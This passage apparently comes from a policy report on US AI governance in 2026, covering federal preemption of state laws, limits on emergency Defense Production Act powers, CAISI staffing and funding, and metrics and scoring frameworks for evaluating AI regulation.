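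Supporters of a single federal rule argue that AI models cross state lines and that 50 sets of requirements would waste time, especially for small developers. Opponents answer that states have acted while Congress has not, and that one weak federal rule could be worse than several strong state ones. The draft's timing supports the opponents' case, because state laws would stop applying at once, while large developers would have up to a year to publish safety plans and hire auditors. It would be safer to keep each state duty in force until a matching federal duty begins. The main bills of late 2026 avoid the problem by leaving stronger state laws in force.

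### Safeguards against abuse

Any power that can stop a dangerous model can also hurt a company the president dislikes. Powers also tend to grow. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have used an ever-wider idea of national defence to subsidise favoured industries. Jeyaretnam reports that Trump formally declared energy shortfalls a defence risk before using the Act for oil in October. A law for controlling AI should therefore include limits from the start:

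- **Published standards.** Companies should know the threshold and the procedure in advance.
- **Deadlines.** The agency should have to decide within a fixed time and give written reasons.
- **Court review.** A judge should hear an urgent challenge within days, and the government should have to prove its case.
- **Reports.** The legislature should learn of every use of the power, including informal requests to delay a release.
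- **Expiry dates.** An order should lapse unless somebody justifies extending it.

The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to be able to override an order. Since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress has generally needed to pass a new law to do so, which the president can veto. An order that expires automatically is a stronger protection. For example, a bill to renew the Defense Production Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the government use certain powers to control the general civilian distribution of a material for only one year. The president could extend this by up to 180 days, but only by personally reporting to Congress that the extension was essential.

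Expiry dates on the powers themselves have a mixed record. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let four of the Defense Production Act's seven original parts lapse in 1953, including the powers to seize property and fix prices. But the whole Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War. It's therefore better to put short time limits on individual orders and longer ones on the underlying law.

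#### The case for secrecy and speed

Officials have good reasons to resist some of these limits. Publishing the evidence for an order could show criminals how to get around a model's safeguards, or reveal what American spies know. A published threshold also encourages companies to design products that fall just below it, as Nvidia did with its chips. And if a company hears that an order is coming, it could publish the model's weights first.

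American surveillance law offers a partial answer. Since 1978 a special court has reviewed secret surveillance, and in an emergency the attorney general can begin surveillance first but must apply to the court within seven days. The main criticism is that the court usually hears only the government. That would be easier to fix in cases about AI models, because the developer already knows about the order and can send lawyers with security clearances. A similar procedure would let officials act within hours but require them to defend their evidence within a week. It would not solve the problem of thresholds, so the law should also let the agency examine a model that falls just below the threshold but performs unusually well.

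### Who should do the work

Several American officials and offices shared the lead on AI in 2026, so a company in trouble might not have known whom to call. A White House office can settle disputes between departments, but it should leave testing and formal orders to the departments, whose heads Congress can question more easily.

CAISI should probably stay in the Commerce Department, because developers already share models with it and moving it would take time. An intelligence agency knows more about real attacks but could publish much less. The president would have less control over an independent agency, but it would take years to build, and since 2020 the Supreme Court has made it easier for presidents to dismiss agency heads.

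Keeping the testers in Commerce may make developers fear that whatever they show them will lead to an order, because the same department sent the June export letter. The June draft in the U.S. House of Representatives would stop any government from regulating a company based on information that the company gives CAISI under its testing duties. This would encourage openness, but officials who learned of a serious danger that way might be unable to act on it. A better rule would protect trade secrets and routine results but make an exception for evidence of serious danger.

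The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, slightly more than Fist and colleagues recommend. Congress would have to provide the money separately. CAISI could also charge fees to large developers and their auditors. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year including overheads, 100 testers would cost $40 million, leaving $60 million for computing and other work. The draft would allow salaries up to the vice president's, about $290,000, which is generous for a civil servant but well below what leading labs pay.

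Two sections of the Defense Production Act could help sooner. Section 703 lets agencies hire people outside the normal civil service process and pay them more. Section 710 allows a reserve of executives who train in advance and join the government in an emergency. The Institute for Law & AI found no active units and says many consider the programme a failure, mainly because of poor funding and management since the Cold War. A reserve of AI engineers could still be valuable in a loss-of-control emergency, as long as nobody investigated their own employer or its rivals. Neither section is among the few that the Congressional Research Service lists as permanent, so both will lapse in December unless Congress acts.

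A country without leading AI developers needs fewer testers but more people who understand contracts, data centres and emergency law, because those are the areas where it has power. Several small countries could fund one testing team together.

### Judging whether the strategy works

Governments like to count what they have published, because those numbers are easy to collect. The measures in the last column say more about safety:

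| Task | Easy to count | Better measure |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Models tested | Share of serious flaws that developers fix before release |
| Protecting weights | Security plans published | Days that government hackers need to reach the weights |
| Cyber defence | Warnings issued | Median days that hospitals and utilities take to install urgent fixes |
| Loss of control | Emergency plan written | Hours needed to stop every copy in a surprise exercise |

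Each measure needs a starting value and a target. If organisations typically take 43 days to install a fix, as in Verizon's study, the government might aim for 14 days by the end of 2027. An improvement could have other causes, so officials should look for fair comparisons. If a shared security service can't reach every hospital at once, choosing the first ones by lottery would let them see whether it helps.

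Exercises should test the law as well as the technology. Officials could issue a mock order to disconnect a data centre, and government lawyers could defend the order before retired judges the same day. A loss would do little harm and would show Congress what to fix in the law.

The strategy also needs dates for revision. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows 3.3-fold in a year and 1.8-fold in six months. A short review every six months is therefore sensible, with an extra one whenever an event disproves a main assumption.

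Scoring frameworks can help with these reviews. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) ask 25 questions about a government's laws, budgets and guidance as a whole, including whether anyone has the staff and authority to carry them out. They tie each score to a specific provision and a cut-off date, and record missing evidence separately instead of treating it as a failure. The framework is useful for finding gaps in a draft, but it scores only what is on paper, and Prabhakar and colleagues say that several evaluators still need to test the method.

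*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly a bill emphasises five goals: safety, national security, civil rights, competition and industrial policy. This can show a legislator what a long bill is mostly about. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of goals involves value judgements. They also warn that commercial chatbots, which some policymakers now use to score bills, give different results depending on the model and the prompt. They don't claim to measure whether a policy is effective or desirable. A bill that discusses safety at length could score highly on safety without giving anyone the power to stop a dangerous model.
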